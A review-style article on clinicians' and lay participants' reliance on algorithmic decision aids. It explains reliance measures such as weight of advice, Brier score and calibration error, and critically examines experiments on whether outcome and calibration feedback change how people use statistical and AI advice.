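# How clinicians rely on algorithmic decision support, and whether feedback on their own accuracy changes it

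## What decision support does, and how reliance on it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse a risk estimate, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a recommendation about one patient, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Risk calculators use facts about the patient to estimate a probability. QCancer, which British general practitioners (GPs) can use from within their record systems, estimates the chance of cancer from a patient's age, risk factors and symptoms. Alerts appear automatically when the record shows a dangerous pattern, such as the early signs of sepsis. Image readers mark or score X-rays and scans. Language models answer clinical questions in prose, sometimes with sources.

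Suppose a GP sees a patient with bowel symptoms and puts the chance of colorectal cancer at 4 in 100, but the QCancer calculator shows 10 in 100. The GP has met the patient and may know things that did not go into the calculation. The calculator is based on a cohort of 2.5 million patients, far more than any doctor will see (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*). The GP must then settle on a figure and decide whether to refer. Researchers use the term "reliance" for how far that final decision follows the tool's output.

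### Two early aids that doctors left alone

In early studies, doctors appear to have neglected decision support. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite two examples. One is a formula that estimates the chance of a heart attack or unstable angina from four facts about the patient's history and three electrocardiogram readings. They write that when its use became optional, doctors applied it to only 2.8% of patients. The other is the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a short set of criteria for deciding which injured ankles need an X-ray. They report that 96% of US emergency physicians knew the rules, and 31% said they used them always or most of the time.

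The original heart study, *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987), tested the formula on real patients at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. Doctors were never required to use it, and even in the first, randomized phase they were free to ignore the result. Staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients (12.6%) in that phase. The researchers then dropped the consent forms and left the worksheets in a dispenser, and doctors used the formula on 2 of the next 71 eligible patients (2.8%).

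It is also not clear that those doctors were wrong. Filling in the sheet took under a minute, and five of the six doctors interviewed had no complaint about the time. But all six said they learned nothing new from the result, and several had noticed that a patient with an old, harmless-looking conduction fault could get the same probability as one whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack. The formula did reduce false alarms among 16 patients in an intermediate unit, but the difference across all 33 patients in monitored beds was not statistically significant, and Corey and Merenstein declined to claim an overall benefit. They also give a good reason why a useful aid might seem useless. In an earlier multicentre trial, the formula reduced unnecessary admissions by 30%, but this meant one changed decision for every 16 patients with chest pain, so a doctor relying on memory would seldom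 notice it helping.

The ankle figures need a different caution because doctors reported their own use of the rules. *Awareness and use of the ottawa ankle and knee rules* (Graham, Stiell and colleagues, 2001) describes a postal survey of emergency physicians in five countries. Fewer than a third of the American, French and Spanish respondents reported frequent use, against more than 70% in Canada and the United Kingdom. American awareness was about as high as Canadian and British awareness, so neither ignorance nor the rules themselves can explain why Americans reported less use than Canadian and British doctors. However, only 49% of the Americans replied. A research summary from the New England Journal of Medicine covers 7,706 ankle injuries at two emergency departments in Ontario. The share of patients sent for X-ray rose from 64.5% in 2001 to 70.3% in 2007, while the share with fractures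 stayed level. An imaging rate can't show whether any one doctor applied the rules, but this rise is hard to reconcile with the frequent use that Canadian doctors had reported.

Counting how often doctors use a tool can also understate its influence. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial at a rural hospital in which residents received probability cards based on the heart-disease formula. The trial failed because admission decisions improved after the researchers explained the tool but before anyone used it.

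### Trust, reliance and two ways to fail

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or praise one mainly because it tends to agree with them. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

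Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than one's own judgement, produces under-reliance. The Pittsburgh doctors' behaviour is weak evidence of aversion, because nobody had established that the formula they ignored was more accurate than they were.

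Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from studies of people who are not clinicians. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance across all fields, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers. Studies of clinicians judging written cases are closer to practice, though no patient is at risk and the researcher already knows the correct answer. Evidence from the care of real patients is scarcer, and the correct answer in those cases may not be known for months.

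### Being sure and being right

Whether a clinician takes advice depends partly on how good she thinks her own judgement is. Sieck and Arkes argue that people compare their confidence in their own method with how well they think the aid performs, so overconfident people reject help they need.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgement turns out right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of judgements that are correct, when the result is positive. For example, a doctor who says she is 80% sure on each of 50 cases and is right on 35 of them (70%) is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

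The Brier score grades the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here N is the number of judgements, fᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and dᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The event can be "this patient has the disease" or "my diagnosis is correct". A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. For the doctor above, each correct case adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each error adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.22.

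If she had said 70% for every case, her calibration would have been perfect, but her score would have been 0.21, barely an improvement, because a constant 70% doesn't distinguish the 15 cases she got wrong from the 35 she got right. A colleague might also be right on 35 of 50, but say 100% on 20 cases and get all of them right, and say 50% on the other 30 and get 15 right. His average confidence is also 70%, so he is just as well calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.15. The gain comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

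The same goes for a tool that has to tell sick patients from well ones. If a fifth of the people arriving with chest pain have a heart attack, a device that prints "20%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Pittsburgh formula had a milder form of this problem. Corey and Merenstein found a correlation of 0.925 between predicted and observed risk, which they took as good calibration, although the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were double the true risk. But the average prediction was 52.5% for patients who had the condition and 28.1% for those who did not, with a good deal of overlap, and they judged the formula's discrimination "only moderate". Sieck and Arkes later described it as highly accurate in distinguishing the two groups, which the original study does not support. Current AI models can also discriminate poorly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity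 Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

### Putting a number on reliance

When the advice is a quantity, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

The GP who began at 4%, saw the tool's estimate of 10% and settled on 7% moved three of a possible six percentage points, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the GP ignores the tool and 1 if the GP adopts its figure. It is undefined if the GP's first estimate already equals the tool's, because the denominator is then zero.

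Researchers commonly interpret a weight below 0.5 as discounting the advice, because someone advised by a randomly chosen peer does best by averaging the peer's estimate with their own. But if a validated calculator is much more accurate than the doctor, the best weight may be close to 1.

An average weight of advice can also hide how much individual responses vary. Pálfi and colleagues gave written cases to 157 GPs and found a mean weight of 0.54, but only 12% of responses landed near the midpoint between the GP's first estimate and the calculator's figure. GPs kept their first estimate in 29.0% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure outright in 27.2%. Some of this may come from the format, since a GP restricted to whole numbers who starts at 4 and sees 5 can only stay or switch. Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the GP was right to give the advice that much weight.

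Two crude measures are common for answers that are simply right or wrong: how often the final answer matches the tool's, and how often people change their answer after seeing the tool's answer. Neither accounts for who was right. The first also counts a doctor as agreeing even if they would have reached the same diagnosis alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer matches the advice. Researchers therefore need to record an answer before the advice appears, so that they can identify the informative cases, where the two differ.

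Two rates summarize those disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopted the tool's advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who follows every output scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores every output scores the reverse.

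In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer written dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer in view. The physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong (110 of 171), and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48).

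### One hundred cases

An invented example shows what those rates are worth. A doctor and a tool each give a yes-or-no answer on 100 cases.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of 100 cases, the doctor alone gets 70 right and the tool alone gets 80. They disagree on 30, and someone who always knew which to believe would get all 30 right and score 90. That person would still get the last 10 wrong, because the doctor and the tool are both wrong there, with no disagreement to raise a doubt.

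If the doctor changes her mind only when the tool disagrees with her, her final score is 60 + 20a + 10s, where a is her rate of adopting correct advice and s is her rate of keeping correct answers. With the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured, she scores about 79, compared with 70 on her own and 80 if she always followed the tool.

The real experiment had a similar result. Its published counts imply that, of 736 answers, only the physician was right on 48 and only the model on 171. The physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with the model's help. The model alone would have scored about 87.5%, and perfect choice, which means taking the correct answer whenever either had it, would have scored about 94%. The gain from perfect choice over the better of the two can be larger outside medicine. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human committees scored 62.5% and a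 model 65.3%, and perfect choice would have beaten either by more than ten points because they erred on different items.

The doctor in the invented example needs to know both her own accuracy and the tool's. If she believes she is right 85% of the time, she has good reason to overrule a tool that is right 80% of the time, and her accuracy stays at 70%. Learning that her true figure is 70% doesn't help if she also believes the tool is right only 60% of the time. Once she knows both figures, her best general policy is to follow the tool whenever they disagree, which raises her accuracy to 80%.

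Getting from 80 towards 90 requires knowing when to trust the tool and when to trust the doctor. Sieck and Arkes report a version of this concern as a reason people leave aids unused. An aid may be right 87% of the time and the unaided diagnostician 74%, but those figures don't show whether a given patient is one for whom the aid is right and the doctor is wrong. Discrimination can partly help identify such patients. Say the doctor feels surest on 12 of the 30 disagreements and is right on 8 of those. If she keeps her own answer on those 12 and follows the tool on the other 18, where it is right 16 times, she scores 84.

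### What feedback can supply

With outcome feedback, a person learns the right answer to each case. With calibration feedback, they learn how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many cases ("when you said 80%, you were right 70% of the time"). Sieck and Arkes tested both on students who could use a statistical aid. Information about the tool's accuracy is different from both kinds of feedback because it describes the tool.

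In the 100-case example, the doctor learns her own score of 70 from calibration feedback and the tool's score of 80 from information about the tool. She could in principle learn both from outcome feedback, along with the kinds of case on which she is more accurate than the tool, but only if she records the tool's answers beside her own and keeps count. Outcomes also arrive one at a time, and often late. Corey and Merenstein needed one to five months, with telephone calls and record reviews, to establish what had been wrong with each patient. A single outcome can also mislead, because symptoms point to a disease only with some probability, so a sound judgement will sometimes turn out wrong. Sieck and Arkes describe the risk that people respond by dropping their best strategy.

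Information about a tool can also be hard to use because its accuracy may be measured differently from the clinician's. Pálfi and colleagues told about half of their GPs that the calculator "discriminated correctly between cancer and non-cancer patients approximately 90% of the time". They explained to the GPs that this meant it gave higher risk estimates to patients with cancer than to patients without. Because the 90% measures how well the calculator ranks patients, a GP who knows that 70% of her own diagnoses are correct can't conclude that the calculator is 20 points more accurate than she is.

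## Calibration feedback and the use of a statistical aid: the laboratory experiments

Sieck and Arkes ran three experiments to test whether overconfidence makes people neglect statistical aids, and whether reducing it makes them use the aids more. The participants were students and employees of Ohio State University, not clinicians, and they made predictions about survey respondents. Later experiments on the same question also used students or other lay volunteers. The results are relevant to medicine only as tests of a mechanism that might also operate in doctors.

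### Overconfidence as a cause

The overconfidence explanation is that people turn down an aid because they compare it with an inflated view of their own judgement. A rival explanation is that handing a judgement to a formula seems dehumanizing or like a dereliction of duty, and people claim skill only to justify avoiding the aid. If so, they would respond to evidence against their claims by looking for another justification. One way to separate the two explanations is to reduce people's overconfidence and then measure how often they use the aid.

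Nobody had done that, although an earlier baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, offered suggestive evidence. As Sieck and Arkes describe it, participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball, then saw three players for each of 19 seasons and guessed which had won the Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them that always picking the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who had done badly on the quiz followed this rule more often and so outscored those who had done well, although the knowledgeable group was more confident. In a 1996 study, professional financial analysts who felt surer of their ability to forecast earnings also relied less on a decision aid. But neither study manipulated confidence, and baseball fans may ignore a rule because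 they enjoy using what they know, whatever they believe about their accuracy.

### The juror task

In the 2005 experiments, participants played a new attorney predicting the views of prospective jurors. They saw five facts about each juror and judged whether that person thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They also gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer was correct. Each juror was a real respondent to a 1993 American survey, so the correct answer was known.

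The aid was a logistic regression, a standard method for turning several facts into a probability. The researchers fitted it to 286 respondents and kept another 184 for the experiment:

p = e^Y / (1 + e^Y)

Y = 0.31 − 0.02A − 0.26P − 0.37C + 0.21R + 0.63S + 0.30PC − 0.27CR

Here p is the probability of a "yes". A is age in years, P is party (from 0 for a strong Democrat to 6 for a strong Republican), and C is 1 for a drinker and 2 for an abstainer. R is attendance at religious services, from 0 to 8, and S is tolerance of premarital sex, from 1 to 4. For a 40-year-old drinker in the middle of the party scale (P = 3), with R = 2 and S = 3, Y is 1.03 and p is about 0.74, so the equation predicts "yes", with a 74% chance of being correct. If the same person thought premarital sex always wrong (S = 1), p would fall to about 0.44 and the equation would predict "no", with a 56% chance of being correct.

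The equation classified 77% of the original respondents correctly and 74% of the held-out ones. Using only the best single fact, the attitude to premarital sex, gave 70% accuracy, and answering "yes" every time gave 60%. Participants were told the 77% figure and warned that the equation might do slightly worse on new people. They could click a button to see the equation's answer and its probability for any juror, and the computer logged every click. They were told they could follow the equation exactly, ignore it or do something in between.

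This set-up separates looking at an aid from following it. The researchers measured following as the share of cases on which a participant's answer matched the equation's. Participants who never had the equation still matched it on 75% of cases, so a match rate of 80% reflects much less deference than it seems to.

### Seeing the right answers

The first experiment tested outcome feedback on 114 students. There was some reason to expect it to work, because expert bridge players, who learn the result of every hand, are very well calibrated about whether they will make their contracts. But Sieck had argued that people judge a case by the first few similar ones that come to mind, so a longer record would not make them better calibrated.

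Each student judged 120 jurors in a first block and another 60 in a second. Half learned each juror's true position during the first block, and about half had access to the equation in both blocks. The results come from the second block, in which nobody received feedback.

Outcome feedback had no clear effect on students' confidence, accuracy or use of the equation during the task. Among students with the equation, average confidence was 76% with feedback and 77% without it, and both groups were right 65% of the time. The feedback group looked at the equation on 30% of trials and the other group on 43%. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant. Access to the equation helped a little, since students without it were right on 61% or 62% of cases. Students with the equation would still have done far better by using its answer every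 time.

After the task, the researchers asked the students how often they and the equation had each been right when they disagreed. Each case had only two possible answers, so one side had to be right, and the computer made the two estimates add up to 100%. Students without feedback put their own accuracy on these cases at 61% on average, and students with feedback put it at 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. Outcome feedback had therefore made students more modest in retrospect, when they had no decisions left to make, but they still thought they had been right about as often as the equation, which was right in about three-quarters of these cases.

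Outcome feedback had a less encouraging effect in an earlier experiment by Arkes and colleagues. Participants used three grades to guess whether a student had made the honours list, and had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Some were also told that people who tried to beat the rule usually did much worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by following it. They departed from it more when they saw the right answer after each case, perhaps because they could see when the rule failed.

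### A graph and a reminder

One objection to the first experiment is that students earning course credit may not have cared about doing well. However, a student who didn't care could have saved effort by copying the equation, and Arkes and colleagues had found that stronger motivation reduced the use of an aid. For the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes nevertheless recruited 148 students and employees and paid them a flat $10 each, which didn't reward accuracy.

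Everyone now had the equation and received outcome feedback in the first block. The researchers added two treatments, separately and together. One was calibration feedback, which participants saw after 120 cases. Bar graphs compared their average confidence with their percentage correct for all cases, then for those where they had agreed with the equation, and then for those where they had disagreed. Participants had to say whether each graph showed good calibration, overconfidence or underconfidence.

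The graphs had no detectable effect. Overconfidence in the second block was between 6 and 8 points in all four groups. Even people who had just seen their own record on disagreements estimated that they were right on about 45% of the new ones, when the true figure was between 25% and 28%. Sieck and Arkes suggest that these people may have thought the first 120 jurors were unusually tricky or refused to believe they were such poor judges, but did not test either explanation.

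The other treatment was a reminder in which the computer asked participants, every 40 cases, whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. In the second block, people who had answered this question looked at the equation more often than those who had not (39% versus 29% of trials without the graphs, and 48% versus 26% with them). Their Brier scores also improved slightly. But their answers matched the equation only a little more often, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the reminder did not reduce overconfidence.

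Use rose without any measurable fall in overconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence explanation. The reminder probably increased use because people could not answer a question about disagreements without having looked at the equation. This led them to click the button often during the first block, and they may have carried on from habit or familiarity. Getting people to look at the equation may be more promising in practice than correcting their opinion of themselves, but the evidence that it changes their actual answers is weak, consisting of one marginal effect.

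### Making people work through their own record

The third experiment tested a more demanding form of calibration feedback on 75 students. They judged 60 jurors without outcome feedback and without knowing that an equation existed. Half then saw a graph of their average confidence and accuracy. With the graph out of view, they had to enter both figures, say whether they were overconfident or underconfident, and say in which direction and by how much they should adjust. They could go back to the graph, but could not continue until every answer was right. All the students then received the equation and began the second block.

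| Second block | No calibration feedback | Calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which students looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |
| Estimated own accuracy on disagreements | 61% | 54% |
| Actual accuracy on disagreements (from the published averages) | 25% | 20% |

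The differences in looking, matching, correct answers and overconfidence were all statistically significant. The students who received feedback, which involved a few minutes of questions about a graph, gained four percentage points of accuracy. That is a useful gain for such a short exercise, but well under half of what they could have gained by always following the equation.

There is less evidence that the feedback worked by making students less sure of themselves. Average confidence in the second block was the same in both groups, so overconfidence fell because the students became more accurate by following the equation. The fall in overconfidence on these trials therefore resulted from using the aid and can't explain why students used it.

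Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not differ. Each click showed students the equation's probability, which averaged about 75%, and those who looked more often may have adopted it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) later supported this idea, finding that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. This made calibration worse for participants who were overconfident but less confident than the AI. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the main experiment could not show whether the feedback had lowered confidence before the equation raised it again.

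The evidence that feedback lowered confidence comes from a small separate check, in which students received the feedback but never saw an equation. Their average confidence was 71.1%, compared with 74.6% in a control group, and accuracy was much the same in both. The p-value was 0.039 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted a fall, but this is weak evidence for the central step of the argument. The fall was also small. The students who received feedback were right on 57.7% of these cases, so they were still overconfident by 13 points.

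The answers about disagreements raise another difficulty for the idea that people choose between their own judgement and an aid by comparing how well each performs. If they did, students who used the equation more should have had a lower opinion of their record against it. Their estimate was lower, at 54% against 61%, but the difference was not significant, and both groups overrated themselves by about 35 percentage points. But students in the feedback group disagreed with the equation on only about 8 of 60 cases, and these may have been the ones where they felt surest. An estimate made afterwards about such cases is a poor guide to what they believed when they first saw the button.

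A simpler explanation would also fit the results. The feedback told students what percentage of jurors they had classified correctly, perhaps 60%, and they soon learned that an equation had classified 77% correctly. Comparing those two numbers could have led them to use the equation, even if they felt no less sure about any particular juror. This explanation is close to the original hypothesis, because people still compare performance, but it attributes the effect to knowing one's accuracy rather than to calibration. Students in the control group never learned their score, so telling the two explanations apart would have required another group that learned its percentage correct but nothing about its confidence. The students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, because they were offered the aid directly after an exercise that stressed their mistakes.

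It is also unclear why this feedback worked when the graphs in the second experiment did not. The researchers credit the deeper processing that the questions required, and they may be right, but they had also removed outcome feedback and withheld the equation until after the graph. Participants in the second experiment, by contrast, had already spent 120 trials with the equation, mostly ignoring it, before they saw how they were doing. It may be easier to influence whether people take up a new aid than to change an existing habit.

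A defensible conclusion is that making people process their own results can increase their use of a good aid. Sieck and Arkes go further and call the evidence that overconfidence is critical "solid, unambiguous", which is too strong when only one of three experiments succeeded and there are doubts about why it worked. They also thought it might be more practical to build people's confidence in the equation, for instance by having them write about why it is useful, than to reduce their confidence in themselves.

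### Putting the two scores side by side

If people's reliance on an algorithm depends on how its accuracy compares with their own, showing them both scores should be enough to change it. Experiments at the University of New South Wales came close to testing this. Psychology students watched a field of moving dots and judged whether the ones moving together were drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and about 53% on hard ones, barely better than guessing. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the students knew this. The best policy was therefore to ask for its answer on every hard display and never on an easy one.

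In an experiment with 162 students, half were shown their accuracy on easy and hard displays after each block. This feedback had no overall effect on how often they asked for the algorithm's answer. Practising on hard displays before the test, which showed students how badly they did, made them ask more often on hard trials. They asked on 40% of these trials, compared with 30% for students who had practised only on easy displays. Both groups asked on only 8% of easy trials.

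Another 65 students saw the algorithm's score next to their own, and about half of them also received a direct hint that it was best to use the algorithm selectively, for hard displays. Students without the hint asked for the algorithm's help on 47% of hard trials and students with it on 56%, a difference that was not significant. Average accuracy on hard displays was 63% without the hint and 65% with it. Students asked for help more often than in the previous experiment, but the pay scheme had also changed, and there was no comparison group that did not see the paired scores.

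So the students used the algorithm mostly where it could help, which suggests that people can tell roughly when they are guessing. But they declined help on about half the trials where they needed it, even though they could see both scores and, in some cases, the answer to the strategic question. Overconfidence can't easily explain that. Each request meant waiting a second, and some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm. Others may have been trying to improve at the task. Doctors may also have reasons to make their own judgement that are unrelated to a mistaken view of their accuracy.

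The same researchers had 55 undergraduates classify mammograms as cancerous or normal, with a marker that was right 70% of the time when it appeared. The marker raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on hard images, to 59%, and by 2 points on easy ones. Because the students were untrained, these results don't show how radiologists would respond.

### Calibrated confidence and AI advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested calibration feedback with people who received advice from an AI model. Online participants in the United States saw eight facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI model was another logistic regression, and it showed a confidence score with each answer. It was right on 15 of the 20 cases in the main task. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten of those cases, where it was right on six, and 90% on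 the other ten, where it was right on nine.

The researchers measured calibration by expected calibration error, which sorts a person's judgements into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgements in band b and N is the total. Expected calibration error differs from overconfidence because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Someone who is 90% confident on ten cases and gets seven right, then 60% confident on another ten and gets eight right, has an average confidence and an accuracy of 75%, so their overconfidence is zero. Their expected calibration error is 20 points.

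In a first study of 94 people, those with larger calibration errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). *As Confidence Aligns* reports a similar correlation between calibration error and under-reliance (0.34), but finds that people with larger calibration errors were less prone to over-reliance (−0.23). The results may conflict because the measure doesn't distinguish overconfident people, who have reason to resist advice, from underconfident people, who have reason to accept it.

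Ma and colleagues then compared three ways of improving calibration in 241 people working without an AI. One group had to consider why their answers might be wrong, one could bet on their answers, and one completed 20 extra cases with feedback. The feedback showed the correct answer to each case and whether the participant had been overconfident or underconfident, and ended with a chart of confidence against accuracy. Considering why an answer might be wrong and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error compared with a control group, but betting did not. Considering why an answer might be wrong was also more mentally demanding. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members thought their confidence was more appropriate than members of the two successful groups did, so people may not notice that they need this kind of help.

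The final study tested whether feedback changed reliance on the AI. Of 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session and 60 did not. All participants answered each case, stated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The feedback group was better calibrated and showed less under-reliance, but the groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance.

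Even the improvement in under-reliance is hard to interpret. The researchers defined under-reliance as the share of cases with correct AI advice on which the person's final answer was wrong. Suppose someone ignores the AI and gets 10 of the 15 cases with correct advice right. Their under-reliance is 33%. If practice raises their score on those cases to 12, their under-reliance falls to 20%, although they still ignore the AI. Something like this may have happened, because the feedback group had seen the answers to 20 practice cases and the control group had not. Before any advice appeared, the feedback group was already more accurate than the control group, and its accuracy of 78% was higher than the AI's 75%.

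The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, a measure that depends less on the person's own skill. They also did not differ significantly in the share of these cases in which people switched to the AI's answer. The feedback group's final accuracy was not significantly better than its initial accuracy. The session seems to have made people better at predicting incomes, but the evidence that it made them better at using advice is much weaker.

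One change in behaviour does look like a result of calibration. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback more often chose the answer stated with higher confidence, whether their own or the AI's. That is sensible if both the person and the AI are well calibrated, but it can still lead to mistakes. The AI gave low confidence on six cases it got right and very high confidence on one it got wrong, so its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20 cases. On such cases, participants who had received feedback made more errors than those who had not. This may partly explain why over-reliance did not fall, since a realistic view of one's own accuracy does not protect against wrong advice that the AI gives with high confidence.

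### Recent evidence

The third juror experiment appears to have no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes calibrating self-confidence as a "relatively underexplored" way to encourage appropriate reliance. Recent work mostly adds further evidence that confidence and reliance are associated. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes one such result from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

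Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same pattern from one decision to the next. They had 27 people answer visual reasoning puzzles and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory, and the study did not manipulate confidence. People may have felt more confident on puzzles they had solved correctly, in which case keeping their answer was often the right choice.

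Participants in that experiment solved 37% of the puzzles alone and only 50% after seeing the AI's answers, even though they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The procedure did not include telling them their own accuracy.

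## Feedback to clinicians on their own judgements: sore throats, chest X-rays and residents' diagnoses

Sieck and Arkes got students to use an equation more by making them work through their own record. A similar exercise could help in medicine if feedback gave clinicians a more accurate view of their own judgement and they then changed their decisions. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. The experiments on calibration used X-ray images and written cases, while the evidence on decisions comes from real patients with sore throats.

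### Interns reading chest X-rays

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, recruited 125 Dutch medical students who were in at least their fourth year and about to start clinical internships. The 116 students who finished the experiment looked at chest X-rays, chose one of five answers for each (four conditions or "no abnormality") and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

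The interns first read 20 X-rays. After each X-ray, one group learned only whether their answer was right, another saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it, and a control group got no feedback. Everyone then read ten new X-rays without feedback.

| Last ten X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49% | 65% | 68% |
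| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Calibration (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

R² here measures how closely interns' average confidence tracked their average accuracy. It is 0 if an intern's confidence does not help predict their accuracy and 1 if the two fall exactly on a straight line. Staal and colleagues conclude from the rise in R² that both kinds of feedback improved calibration.

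That conclusion is shaky. R² has the same weakness as the correlation that Corey and Merenstein used for the Pittsburgh heart formula, because it would be just as high if every intern were 30 points too confident. The R² values, 0.05 and 0.19, are also low, and each group had only about 40 interns. A standard comparison of the underlying correlations gives a p-value of about 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

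The averages are more informative. If a rating of 6 means 60% sure, which is only roughly true, the control group's confidence was 8 points above its accuracy. In the two feedback groups, confidence was 1 and 4 points below accuracy. But accuracy was 16 to 19 points higher with feedback, and confidence only about 6, so the gap closed mainly because the interns got better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the interns estimated their confidence better or simply became more accurate.

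Feedback that makes an intern better at reading X-rays could reasonably lead her to rely less on decision support, because she needs it less. If the feedback only teaches her how often she is wrong, she has more reason to take the tool's advice.

The feedback also seems to have done little to help interns on difficult X-rays, where they most needed to doubt themselves. Across all three groups, accuracy fell from 65% on easy X-rays to 40% on difficult ones, but average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. On the difficult X-rays, R² was no higher than 0.02 in any group. However, only two of the last ten X-rays were difficult, which is too few to show that feedback fails on hard cases.

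### Easy cases and hard cases

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, found that feedback helped with easier material. In their study, 42 medical specialists and 43 second-year medical students diagnosed three written cases, and about half of the participants saw the correct diagnosis after each one. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback.

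The researchers scored each diagnosis as 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and converted each confidence rating to the same three values. They then averaged the gap between the two:

Miscalibration = (1/n) × Σ |cᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the number of cases, cᵢ is the converted confidence on case i, and aᵢ is the score for the diagnosis. A result of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Participants who had received feedback averaged 0.18 on the new cases, against 0.26 for those who had not (p = 0.049). Diagnostic scores over all six cases averaged 0.79 in both groups, so greater skill does not easily explain the difference.

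The improvement may still not reflect better self-knowledge. The specialists' average diagnostic score was 0.91, and someone who is nearly always right can be well calibrated by claiming high confidence every time. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* that participants may have done something similar. After seeing how well they did on the first cases, they may have set their confidence to match and kept it there, without considering how likely they were to be right about each new patient.

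Kuhn and colleagues repeated the test with harder cases. They asked 69 first-year GP residents to diagnose 12 written cases, including heart failure, panic disorder and multiple sclerosis. After each case, half the residents saw the correct diagnosis next to their own and had to compare the two. The residents scored 42% on average, and feedback did not improve their calibration. Miscalibration was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without, which was not a statistically significant difference.

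A further, unplanned analysis suggests that feedback went wrong by lowering confidence mostly on correct diagnoses, where the residents were already too unsure of themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, residents without feedback gave an average confidence of 6.5 when they were right and 5.3 when they were wrong, compared with 5.9 and 5.1 for residents with feedback. The gap between right and wrong answers was narrower with feedback, at 0.8 points rather than 1.2, so if anything the residents' confidence became less useful for telling good diagnoses from bad ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious about everything.

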